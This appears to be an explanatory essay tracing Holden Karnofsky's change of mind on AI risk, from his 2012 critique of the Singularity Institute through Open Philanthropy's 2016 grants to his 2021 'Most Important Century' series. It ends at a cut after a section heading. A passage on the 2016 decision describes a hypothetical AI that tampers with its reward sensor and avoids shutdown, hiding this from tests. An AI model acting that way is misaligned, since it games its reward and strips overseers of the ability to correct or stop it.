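# Holden Karnofsky's Change of Mind on AI: From GiveWell to the "Most Important Century" Series

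## What Karnofsky believed at GiveWell, and why he opposed funding the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky is an American philanthropy executive and a writer on artificial intelligence (AI). In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld, both former hedge-fund analysts, founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for recommending charities with strong evidence and measurable results. Part of GiveWell later became a separate grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led and which is now called Coefficient Giving. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked on making advanced AI safe and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2012 Karnofsky published a long case against funding it. By 2016 he had made the risks of advanced AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, and in 2021 he argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI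 could make this the most important century in history.

How much Karnofsky changed his mind depends on what he believed at the start, and he wrote much of that down at the time.

### GiveWell's standards

GiveWell mainly looked for international aid charities it could recommend to donors with no expertise. *Our Criteria* (2012) describes these charities as "proven, cost-effective, scalable." A charity needed strong evidence that it improved lives, low costs for what it achieved, and the capacity to use more money, and it had to be willing to open its work to inspection. The staff put only limited weight on numerical estimates of cost-effectiveness. *New GiveWell Top Charities* (2011) lists the two top-ranked organizations that December: the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies insecticide-treated bed nets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which fights parasites.

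Programs like these let people try something, see the result, adjust and try again. Karnofsky thought the lack of such feedback loops was one of the main reasons nonprofits fail, and he used them to judge whether a project was likely to work (a test he gave less weight by 2016, when Open Philanthropy published *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*). He applied the test to AI as early as August 2010. In the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short post about the Institute, he wrote that projects with some tangible short- or medium-term impact were more accountable, more open to reality checks and more likely to succeed.

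He was, however, willing to fund risky projects. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) set aside about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and at least $1 million for giving opportunities of any kind in any sector. A month later, in *GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) put "upside", the potential to go extremely well, first among his criteria, and remarked that handing out bed nets by established methods had little of it. He would accept a project that might fail so long as GiveWell could recognize the failure and learn from it. But he would not estimate the expected good of every project and fund whichever had the highest estimate.

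### The case against literal expected values

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky explained his distrust of such calculations in August 2011, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. He criticized donors who multiply several guesses together, observe that the product is as likely to be too low as too high, and then treat it as the true worth of the donation. He pointed out that, by this method, a person about to ruin a $1,000 suit to save a drowning child should walk on if a wild guess suggests that $1,000 of medical research would save two. He thought people reasoned the same way when they held that charities working against human extinction must be the best because any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

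His remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. His example was BeerAdvocate, a site that ranked beers by users' reviews. It in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66, so a beer with a single five-star review scored about 3.8, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scored about 4.9.

For charities Karnofsky used a more general version, with the mathematics written up by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Suppose the prior is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate is x, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation e. The adjusted expectation is the average of the two means, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

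adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this reduces to x/(1 + e²). Some illustrative cases:

| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 |

The last row shows Karnofsky's answer to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. However small the chance that the threat is real, the stranger can name a number large enough that a naive expected-value calculation favors paying. Karnofsky supposed that the error grows with the claim, so that an estimate of X could easily be 0 or 2X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), a little under 1/X, so once X exceeds 1, raising the stakes weakens the case for paying. If a donor instead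 only allows for a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless, the adjusted value is 0.0001X, which keeps growing with the claim. For a claim of 1,000, this gives 0.1, a hundred times the Bayesian figure of about 0.001.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the giving organization Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that donors should shrink shaky estimates, but denied that a normal or log-normal distribution was right for the mugging case. A normal prior makes an outcome a thousand standard deviations from the mean almost impossible, whereas a prior with fatter tails can leave a large claim with much more weight. The spread of the prior matters too. Another commenter, David Barry, took a published figure of roughly $100 per life saved for work on a parasitic disease and assumed that it came from the top 5% of such charities. If the middle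 95% spanned four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, the prior expectation would be about $4,500 per life; if they spanned one order of magnitude, it would be about $260.

Karnofsky admitted on the GiveWell blog that he could not usefully state his own prior for charities, and that he trusted his intuitions more than the formal model. Amodei summarized his position as accepting expected value as a goal but doubting it as a working procedure. So the model gave donors a reason to ask for stronger evidence for larger claims, but it could not show that AI risk was a bad cause or settle how skeptical donors should be about AI to begin with.

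Karnofsky had already made this argument about the Institute in 2010. He wrote that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures, but that he would not invest on the basis of a story with no serious empirical grounding just because its claimed stakes were huge. The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that a person who cannot give exact odds may still be sure that they exceed some low threshold, and that this can be enough to justify acting. The Institute did not defend the mugging argument either. When Karnofsky interviewed its staff in February 2011 and said he would not back a project on an infinitesimal chance of success, they agreed. Their real disagreement with him was over the Institute's chances, which they thought were much better than that.

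### The conversation with Jaan Tallinn

In the same interview, the staff had named Jaan Tallinn as one of their most impressive supporters. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had looked for a good rebuttal to their ideas, found none and become a donor. Karnofsky said a conversation with Tallinn might push him toward changing his mind. The two spoke by phone on May 10, with Amodei also on the line, and continued by email until late June (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

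Karnofsky's first objection was that it was too early to work on AI safety, which he said was a bit like designing Facebook before the Internet was in use, or even before the computer existed. He expected better tools to come along first, and people using them to quickly overtake anything the Institute had worked out by hand. Tallinn answered that he put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared himself to a patient with a terminal disease, for whom sitting and waiting is the worst choice. He added that the work felt like defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look quite unlike what anyone expected, and that the steps people took to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

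In the emails, Karnofsky described what became the central idea of his 2012 critique. He imagined a program that would consider possible actions, predict the outcome of each, score it against what the user had asked for, and report the best one, as Google Maps does with routes. Tallinn replied that such a program would be unstable in practice, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that kept asking it questions and carried out the answers. The combination would be a powerful agent. Karnofsky granted that this was probably possible, and that the system would be enormously dangerous if a greedy or malicious person used it. But he thought the danger would then come from the user, and that research on an AI's values would do little to reduce it.

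By the end, Tallinn and Karnofsky had found that they disagreed about how likely Karnofsky's scenario was. Tallinn counted three assumptions in it: the first general AI would be of the Google Maps kind, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to build a different kind. He put the chance that all three would hold at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky thought something like this scenario was likely, but thought it even more likely that narrower AI systems would make the Institute's work obsolete before general AI arrived. They disagreed little about timing. Tallinn saw at least a 10% chance of human-level general AI within two decades, and Karnofsky replied that this did not sound unreasonable.

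### The three objections of 2012

In May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) posted "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many of the Institute's supporters wrote. He restated the Institute's argument roughly as follows. Someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. It will probably act to maximize a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, and humans will be unable to stop it. Most possible utility functions would lead it to wipe humanity out. People should therefore work out in advance how to specify a "Friendly" utility function, one in harmony with what humans want.

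Karnofsky's first objection was that even a "Friendly" AGI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of a catastrophe above 90% if someone switched one on, even if the Institute had a proof that its design was safe and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. The proof might formalize the wrong values, the right values might have unforeseen consequences, or the machine might have a flawed understanding of the world that became apparent only after it had begun to change things. He cited a comparison with cryptography, where experts still find errors in security proofs after decades of practice. His objection rested on GiveWell's long-standing view that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, since this plan allowed no trial run.

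Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, accepted most of this. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), he added further ways a Friendly design could fail, but concluded that not trying would be worse, since an AI built without such care would almost certainly be unfriendly. He seems to have been right that the objection has little force on its own. Even if the most careful preparation leaves a 90% chance of disaster, that is hardly a reason to prepare less unless some safer kind of machine is available. Yudkowsky also questioned the number, arguing that human values are complicated but finite, and asking how anyone could know in advance that a hundred experts would miss something.

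Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute had ignored the difference between tool AI and agent AI. A tool calculates which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data, and shows the user the result, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring options. An agent makes the same calculation and then executes the action. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best; a user who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software worked this way, so AGI probably would too. People could then use a tool-AGI to study safety and to test a utility function before giving it to any agent. He thought the Institute was encouraging the more dangerous course by building toward agents.

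In a separate reply to this, Yudkowsky argued that a tool and an agent need much the same internal machinery, including a predictive model of the world that includes the user, and therefore need the same specialists to make them safe. He also argued that "show the user a plan" hides difficulties that appear once someone has to program it. A tool might propose a DNA sequence to cure a disease when no human could check that the resulting protein would work, and a program that chooses explanations by their effect on the user has begun to steer the user. He also disputed that software normally waits for approval, since stability control in cars and high-frequency trading programs do not. Muehlhauser added that the power of agents gives teams an incentive to build them, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could still build an agent.

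Karnofsky had foreseen a race of this sort. He wrote that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent for the sake of power would not use Friendliness theory either, and that the proper defense was security against such people. That is a fair point about reckless programmers, but it overlooks ordinary customers. Companies now widely run the leading models as agents, often with a fairly simple program that repeatedly calls the model and carries out its proposals, much as Tallinn had described. The tool argument has failed as a forecast of how people would use AI. A tool may still be safer than an agent, but that is less reassuring when so many users prefer agents.

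The third objection was that the Institute's scenario was too specific. It required a sudden jump to AGI, but specialized systems were already overtaking humans in one domain after another and might transform the world first. It also assumed that intelligence and good behavior would be separate, whereas the programmers of the question-answering system Watson or the phone assistant Siri had judged intelligence largely by whether the answers were helpful. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the contrast between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. This estimate is separate from his first, which applied only if someone built and released an all-powerful agent. Together, the three objections led him to expect that the Institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it had any, it would increase the danger.

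Muehlhauser replied that the case did not depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines will eventually perform most tasks, that they will not necessarily do what people like, and that research can improve the odds and should begin now because the problems may take a long time to solve. His argument was stronger than Karnofsky's on the general risk, since a gradual transition could still end with machines in control. But such a broad argument does less to answer Karnofsky's doubt about whether one small group's theory, written before anyone knew what the machines would look like, would turn out to be useful.

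### The Institute as an organization

The rest of the critique concerned competence. The Institute was attempting something new, so Karnofsky could not judge it by the past results of similar programs and had to judge the people. He found few impressive endorsements. The investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported the Institute, but he had not seen either endorse its specific views, and he suspected that both disagreed with them. Muehlhauser conceded that endorsements were lacking and said that, to his knowledge, the Institute had not tried very hard to get them.

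Karnofsky also thought that the Institute resisted feedback loops. If its staff had rare insight into AI, he argued, they should be able to turn some of it into a commercial product in a harmless area such as speech recognition or translation, which would bring in money and test their abilities. In the February 2011 interview, the staff had told him that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI might be dangerous. Muehlhauser later said more simply that such products would distract from the mission, though he agreed that the Institute should test itself where it could. He noted that nobody can get quick feedback on a forecast about the next 30 years. Karnofsky was asking for evidence of general ability because evidence of success at the Institute's particular task could not arrive in time to guide a donor.

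Karnofsky also cited a theft at the Institute, which in 2009 lost $118,803, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. He saw this as a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and complained that the Institute had never properly explained it in public. Muehlhauser reported that two former employees had taken the money, that the Institute had won judgments requiring them to repay all of it and had recovered several thousand dollars, and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly. He also admitted that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He had conceded much of this before publication, after reading a draft, and Karnofsky counted that in the Institute's favor.

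### What he did not dispute

Karnofsky never dismissed the danger of AI during these years. In June 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that there were "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He confirmed in January 2012 that he still thought so. In the February 2011 interview, he told the Institute's staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could end humanity.

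The 2012 post is consistent with this. In it, Karnofsky called reducing global catastrophic risks, particularly those that might involve human extinction, a "relatively high-potential cause" and put it on the working agenda of GiveWell Labs. He advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a fund earmarked for such work until a better organization appeared. He also listed other common doubts, such as whether AGI was close, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack humans. He wrote that if these had been the only objections, he would have found the Institute's case strong enough to invest in. His refusal therefore rested on the three objections and on his view of the staff. He offered to read up to 50,000 words of authorized replies, and said that clear answers, or more impressive achievements and endorsements, could change his mind.

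## What changed his mind by 2016, and what Open Philanthropy did

In September 2016 Karnofsky posted a long personal document tracing how his views had changed since 2007. He summarized it on Open Philanthropy's blog in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), where he wrote that he had gone from a skeptic to an advocate of funding work on AI risk. He now took the risk more seriously, thought better of the effective altruism community (a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with given resources), and insisted less on feedback loops. His view on AI changed largely because he came to interpret the experts' silence differently.

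### The silence of the experts

When Karnofsky first heard the Institute's case about value alignment, the problem of making a powerful AI system pursue aims that fit human values, in 2007, he did not feel qualified to judge it. He looked at who agreed with the Institute and found almost nobody with relevant credentials. He assumed that a topic this important would have a community of experts, and that if they were silent, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to share. In 2011 he noticed that friends in technical fields found his idea of tool AI intuitive, and he began to think it was the experts' counterargument, so his tool objection of 2012 was also a guess about what computer scientists privately believed.

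But experts also say nothing about subjects they have never considered. Karnofsky could tell the two explanations apart only by seeing how researchers responded to the arguments.

He began to find out after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. They gave him the impression that their colleagues had little interest in the topics that concerned MIRI, as the Institute now called itself, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious. These colleagues did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk.

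In January 2014 his staff began a brief study of the cause. The writeup, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists conversations between February and April with three senior computer scientists: Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State. In June Karnofsky wrote that researchers were probably failing to act despite a reasonable chance that action would help, and that if so he hoped to make the cause a priority. He did not yet know what to do about it. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, later read him a remark from a 2014 conversation with MIRI, in which he had said he could see a way to do a lot of good in Africa but none that he felt good about for the far future.

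Karnofsky was most surprised by the reception of *Superintelligence*, a book the philosopher Nick Bostrom published later in 2014 about how machines far more intelligent than humans might escape human control. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it drew a good deal of favorable attention, and Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky's friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He saw no AI researcher respond to it with an argument similar to his own about tools.

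This was better evidence than the earlier silence, because researchers with strong counterarguments now had an obvious occasion to present them. However, Karnofsky and his staff judged the replies themselves. Open Philanthropy pointed to a discussion of the book on Edge.org as representative, and found most of the criticism there unconvincing. Many critics attacked the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions, but the danger described in the book was a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal. Even if the staff judged the replies correctly, weak rebuttals showed only that the experts had not refuted the argument.

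Karnofsky paused the study when he learned that the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, was planning a conference on AI in Puerto Rico for January 2015. Two people attended for Open Philanthropy. After the conference, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk committed $10 million to such research. In March Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update", though it still ranked biosecurity above AI and was unsure how much more funding from other donors the field could use after Musk's commitment.

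Karnofsky recognized that the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom. Open Philanthropy argued in its writeup that the letter was a reason for concern either way, because signers either had loss of control in mind and were taking the danger seriously, or had not thought about it and were neglecting a question they were well placed to examine. Since this argument reaches the same conclusion on both readings, the letter gives it little support. The reports from the conference mattered more to Karnofsky, because they helped convince him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

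By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk. The subject mixed technical and social questions, had no bearing on any recognizable near-term problem, and belonged to no particular branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

### Deep learning and the tool argument

Technical progress also weakened his 2012 position. Deep learning fits very complex models to large amounts of data, and reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the actions that earn the most reward. A system trained by reinforcement learning already acts, so Karnofsky came to think that an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both methods also produce programs whose workings are extremely hard to inspect, while his tool AI was supposed to show its user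 how it had reached its answer. In 2012 he had recognized that either problem might arise but thought both unlikely.

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 only that he saw a greater risk that tool AI would prove infeasible, not that he had abandoned the idea. In its writeup, Open Philanthropy still considered it plausible that advanced tools would come before agents.

In 2016 he listed deep learning among the secondary reasons for his change. Years later he told Patel that progress in AI accounted for nearly half of his shift since 2014, and that most of the rest came from continuing to think about the subject. The two accounts are compatible because the later one covers several more years of progress. He also told Patel that his main objection in 2014 had been that the story sounded crazy, which fits his earlier habit of assuming that people had rejected "wacky" ideas for good reasons.

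### Effective altruists, Bentham and Bell Labs

Karnofsky had known people from what became the effective altruism community since 2007. He enjoyed their style of argument but gave their conclusions little weight. Arguments like Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" bothered him. That essay, about five pages long, concludes that anyone trying to maximize expected utility should minimize existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. When he tried such arguments on friends, they thought the arguments sounded crazy but were hard to refute. He also saw few accomplishments in the community, and tried to become more like people who had accomplished things.

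By 2016 he regarded effective altruists as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group. As he got to know MIRI's staff and Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute better, he found that they generally argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10% rather than infinitesimal ones. Open Philanthropy's own research had led it to farm animal welfare and biosecurity, which effective altruists already favored. Several effective altruist organizations had also lasted longer and seemed better run than he had expected.

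One of his main reasons for trusting them more was that they had taken up AI risk early. But he also wrote that trusting them more had made him more willing to believe their arguments about AI. Karnofsky acknowledged that his changes of mind had driven one another, so they should not count as independent evidence.

Karnofsky changed his mind about feedback loops largely through reading history. His staff had looked through 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, and he was surprised by how many impressive ones had worked roughly as planned, with little of the trial and error he had thought necessary. Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the US defense research agency DARPA had faced little competition or accountability, yet had produced great value through risky long-term investments. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who pioneered utilitarianism, had reasoned from simple principles to conclusions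 that many people found repugnant. Karnofsky would have expected many of those conclusions to look badly misguided by now, but he found that Bentham had called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalization of homosexual acts.

People remember the thinkers and laboratories that succeeded, so a list like this can mislead. Karnofsky replied that many of the philanthropic successes came from a handful of the largest foundations, not from a lucky few among thousands, and that many of the scientists he read about had been right in several unrelated fields. His answer about the foundations is reasonable. For the rest, he relied on impressions from his own reading, of which he admitted he had kept no good records, and we cannot tell from those impressions how often such reasoning fails. He still valued feedback loops, thought effective altruists gave them too little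 weight, and considered GiveWell's top charities a very defensible choice for donors with little time.

In April 2016 Karnofsky described what he called hits-based giving on the Open Philanthropy blog. This meant funding many projects that were likely to fail, in the hope that a few would succeed on a very large scale. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with one that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both grants would prevent 500 deaths in expectation, and he considered them equally promising. His examples of past hits included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill.

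Karnofsky had wanted projects with large upside since 2011, but he now argued that insisting on strong evidence, expert agreement or a full written justification would rule out many of the best opportunities. But without them, outsiders can hardly tell a good grant from a bad one. He accepted that Open Philanthropy would often look overconfident and underinformed, and sometimes might be. To judge grants, he relied on close study of each field and on advisers he trusted.

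### The decision of May 2016

Karnofsky made the public case for prioritizing AI in two posts. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed definition, which any one of the following would satisfy:

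- AI systems able to do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a change
- AI systems able to perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology centered on AI that becomes the main driver of such a change

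AI could meet this definition without matching humans at everything, so the term also covered the specialized systems Karnofsky had pointed to in 2012.

He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He held this view with "moderate robustness", meaning he was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would also put the chance at 10% or more. He held with "high robustness" that the chance was at least 1%.

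Surveys gave him some support. In the one he found most useful, leading researchers estimated when there would be a 10% chance of machines able to do most human professions, with a median answer of 2024 and a mean of 2034. But he suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff, and he put more weight on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Together with three other early-career researchers, they listed the kinds of reasoning that humans could do and AI could not. It wasn't clear that the list was very long, and many of the problems on it might have overlapping solutions. None clearly required decades of trial and error. The group's combined estimates pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

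Recent results made this easier to believe. In a leading image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, lower than a trained human's 5.1%. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players, four games to one. Karnofsky thought it possible that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough for transformative AI.

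He denied that this was another Pascal's Mugging. His estimate would have fallen below 10% if the list of unsolved problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had given lower estimates. He gave a probability of 5% or less to some other striking developments over the same period, such as meat grown from stem cells becoming competitive with ordinary meat. This is a good answer to the charge that he had picked a number only because he could not rule it out. Readers still could not check the forecast, since the researchers had not published their list, and Karnofsky said he did not expect to convince readers. He also said he could find no solid justification for a figure below 10%, which left the burden of proof with the doubters.

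In the second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, Karnofsky applied Open Philanthropy's usual tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He considered AI important because of how much it might change, and because authoritarians or terrorists might misuse it or an AI system might cause a catastrophe by accident. His example of an accident was a system that learns to tamper with the sensor reporting its reward and then avoids being shut down. Tests might not reveal the problem, because the system might not try this until it was quite sophisticated. He guessed that a global catastrophe of this sort was not very likely, since people would take precautions, and he expected AI to do more good than harm.

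On neglectedness, he found only a few organizations working to reduce these risks, most of them connected to effective altruism and with little overlap with mainstream AI research. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that it was too early to do useful work, and he had continued to expect future AI to look too different from current systems for early work to help. He now gave that argument less weight, because transformative AI might arrive within 20 years and because he had heard about specific problems that researchers could already study, such as how to build systems that infer human values from behavior or notice when their circumstances have changed.

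Karnofsky committed mainly staff time. He saw few grants ready to make, and senior staff were scarcer than money. He planned to give AI more of their time that year than any other focus area, and to review the decision after about a year. He also listed reservations. He considered the forecast highly debatable and thought Open Philanthropy might be in an "echo chamber" of advisers and effective altruists. Alarming press coverage could lead to premature regulation. AI companies might solve the problem without help, catastrophic accidents might be fairly easy to prevent, and planning for something so distant could be futile.

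### The first grants

By then, Open Philanthropy had already made one sizable AI grant. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* records a $1,186,000 award in August 2015. The Future of Life Institute was distributing about $6 million of Musk's donation and had received nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy added its money because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. This partly answered the worry that Musk had left nothing for other donors to do. In September, GiveWell (2015) reported that it had raised the priority of AI risk and was considering a full-time hire.

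A year later, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to MIRI. MIRI (2016) announced the grant on September 6, the day Karnofsky published the summary of his changes of mind, and called it the largest it had ever received. Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics had helped review five of MIRI's recent results, and a program officer, Daniel Dewey, had spent about 100 hours trying to understand its research program. They judged the total output comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year.

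MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion. Open Philanthropy conceded that few people were clearly qualified to assess the work. It also wanted to bring more researchers into the field, and to give MIRI credit for writing about the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. Karnofsky had accepted that MIRI was working on an important problem, but he remained unconvinced by its research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years.

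In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced its largest early AI grant, $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group and later the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee safety and governance work with another board member. Open Philanthropy argued that if transformative AI came soon, the groups building it would have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that its main effect was to give each organization the other's endorsement.

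Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended more on the partnership than on the money. It planned to assess after three years whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping. In his interview with Patel, Karnofsky said the grant was partly meant to help govern OpenAI at a crucial early stage, and acknowledged that some people thought the company had been bad for the world on balance.

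### Did his friends persuade him?

Karnofsky expected readers to wonder whether he had simply absorbed the views of the people around him. In his September 2016 document, he called his changing social circle a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had argued with him about the Institute in 2010 and now worked at Open Philanthropy. Some of his exposure to effective altruists' views came through Beckstead. He wrote that he had little social contact with the community beyond his housemates.

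In May 2016 Karnofsky described his technical advisers Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and warned that they were fairly junior and not a representative sample of researchers. When it announced the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela and lived in the same house as Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had already defended such arrangements in his post on hits-based giving, arguing that if he barred his friends from advising him or seeking grants, he would lose some of the people whose judgment he valued most. His safeguards were to disclose these ties to decision-makers, look hard for opposing views, and consult staff without them. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships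 with partner organizations.

The timing counts against the idea that social influence alone changed Karnofsky's mind. He had known people who worried about AI since 2007, but for years they did not persuade him. Amodei was already advising him in 2011, but doubted then whether anyone could usefully prepare. The advisers were also unimpressed by most of the MIRI research they reviewed in 2016, which does not suggest that they were merely passing on the community's enthusiasm. Social pressure could also have kept Karnofsky skeptical in the earlier years. He considered whether he had held out from stubbornness or to avoid associating with low-status people and ideas, and wrote that it did not feel that way to him.

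Even so, much of Karnofsky's evidence came through friends, who told him what their colleagues thought and helped write the list behind the 10% forecast. He reported that by May 2016 his staff had also requested 35 conversations with researchers they did not already know well, seeking out skeptics in particular, and had held 25. Most of these researchers seemed generally supportive, but most had not spent much time on the subject, and a few prominent researchers whom the staff expected to be highly skeptical declined to talk. Short conversations could catch an obvious mistake, but they were a weak test of a forecast that came out of months of discussion among friends. Friendship probably explains little of his change of mind about the experts' silence, since anyone could read the reactions to Bostrom's book, but it may explain more of his confidence that transformative AI could be only 20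 years away.

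## The argument of the 2021 series, step by step

In 2021 Karnofsky defended a much larger claim than the one behind his 2016 decision. He posted an outline, *"Most important century" series: roadmap* (2021), on Cold Takes on June 30 and published the argument over the next eleven weeks.

In *The Most Important Century*, the collected edition, Karnofsky wrote that technologies developed this century had a good chance of ending the period in which "humans as we know them" were the main force in world events. Whatever replaced them would then create highly stable civilizations that filled the galaxy for billions of years. He thought it very unclear whether this would be good or bad.

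In later rough estimates, he put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two thirds. If it came, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force. If that happened too, he saw at least a 50% chance that their successors could build a lasting galaxy-wide civilization. Multiplying these gives at least a one-third chance that the first part of the claim is true and at least a one-sixth chance that both parts are. He summarized his own estimate as 15–30%.

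In *The "most important century" blog post series*, a summary on Cold Takes, Karnofsky claimed little or no originality. He traced much of his thinking to Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman. He also called the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky very influential, though nine years earlier he had advised donors against funding Yudkowsky's institute.

### Why every view of the future looks strange

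Karnofsky first addressed the strangeness of the claim, which he said was probably the biggest single reason he had doubted such arguments for years. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he argued that people who reject his view must also believe something strange.

In Karnofsky's own view, AI could set off an explosion in productivity by 2100, and people or their digital descendants could then begin to settle the galaxy. Reaching its outer edge at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft would take about 1.4 billion years, though he thought the real time would probably be much shorter. If so, people alive today would be among the first of a vast number, living just as an almost lifeless galaxy began to fill up.

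A "conservative" might accept all this but expect it to take 500 years, or even 100,000, with many civilizations rising and falling along the way. On a chart of the galaxy's whole history, that view and Karnofsky's differ by less than a pixel, so the conservative view also implies that we live at an extraordinary time.

A "skeptic" thinks humanity will never spread through the galaxy. Settling other planets may be impossible, nobody may want to do it, or humanity may destroy itself first. Karnofsky did not count extinction caused by AI, since the AI might then spread through the galaxy itself. He gave these possibilities a combined chance of more than 50%. But he thought it was strange to be almost certain that one of them is true, because that takes great confidence about the limits of technology or the choices of people in the far future.

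He also discussed the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. He favored the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean our species has already taken the least likely steps toward settling the galaxy. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would have made him much less confident in his view.

This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the claim just because it makes our time special, but it is much weaker support for singling out this century. There are 1,000 centuries in 100,000 years, and someone who expects humanity to expand at some point in that period has no reason yet to pick this one.

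### Why steady growth cannot last

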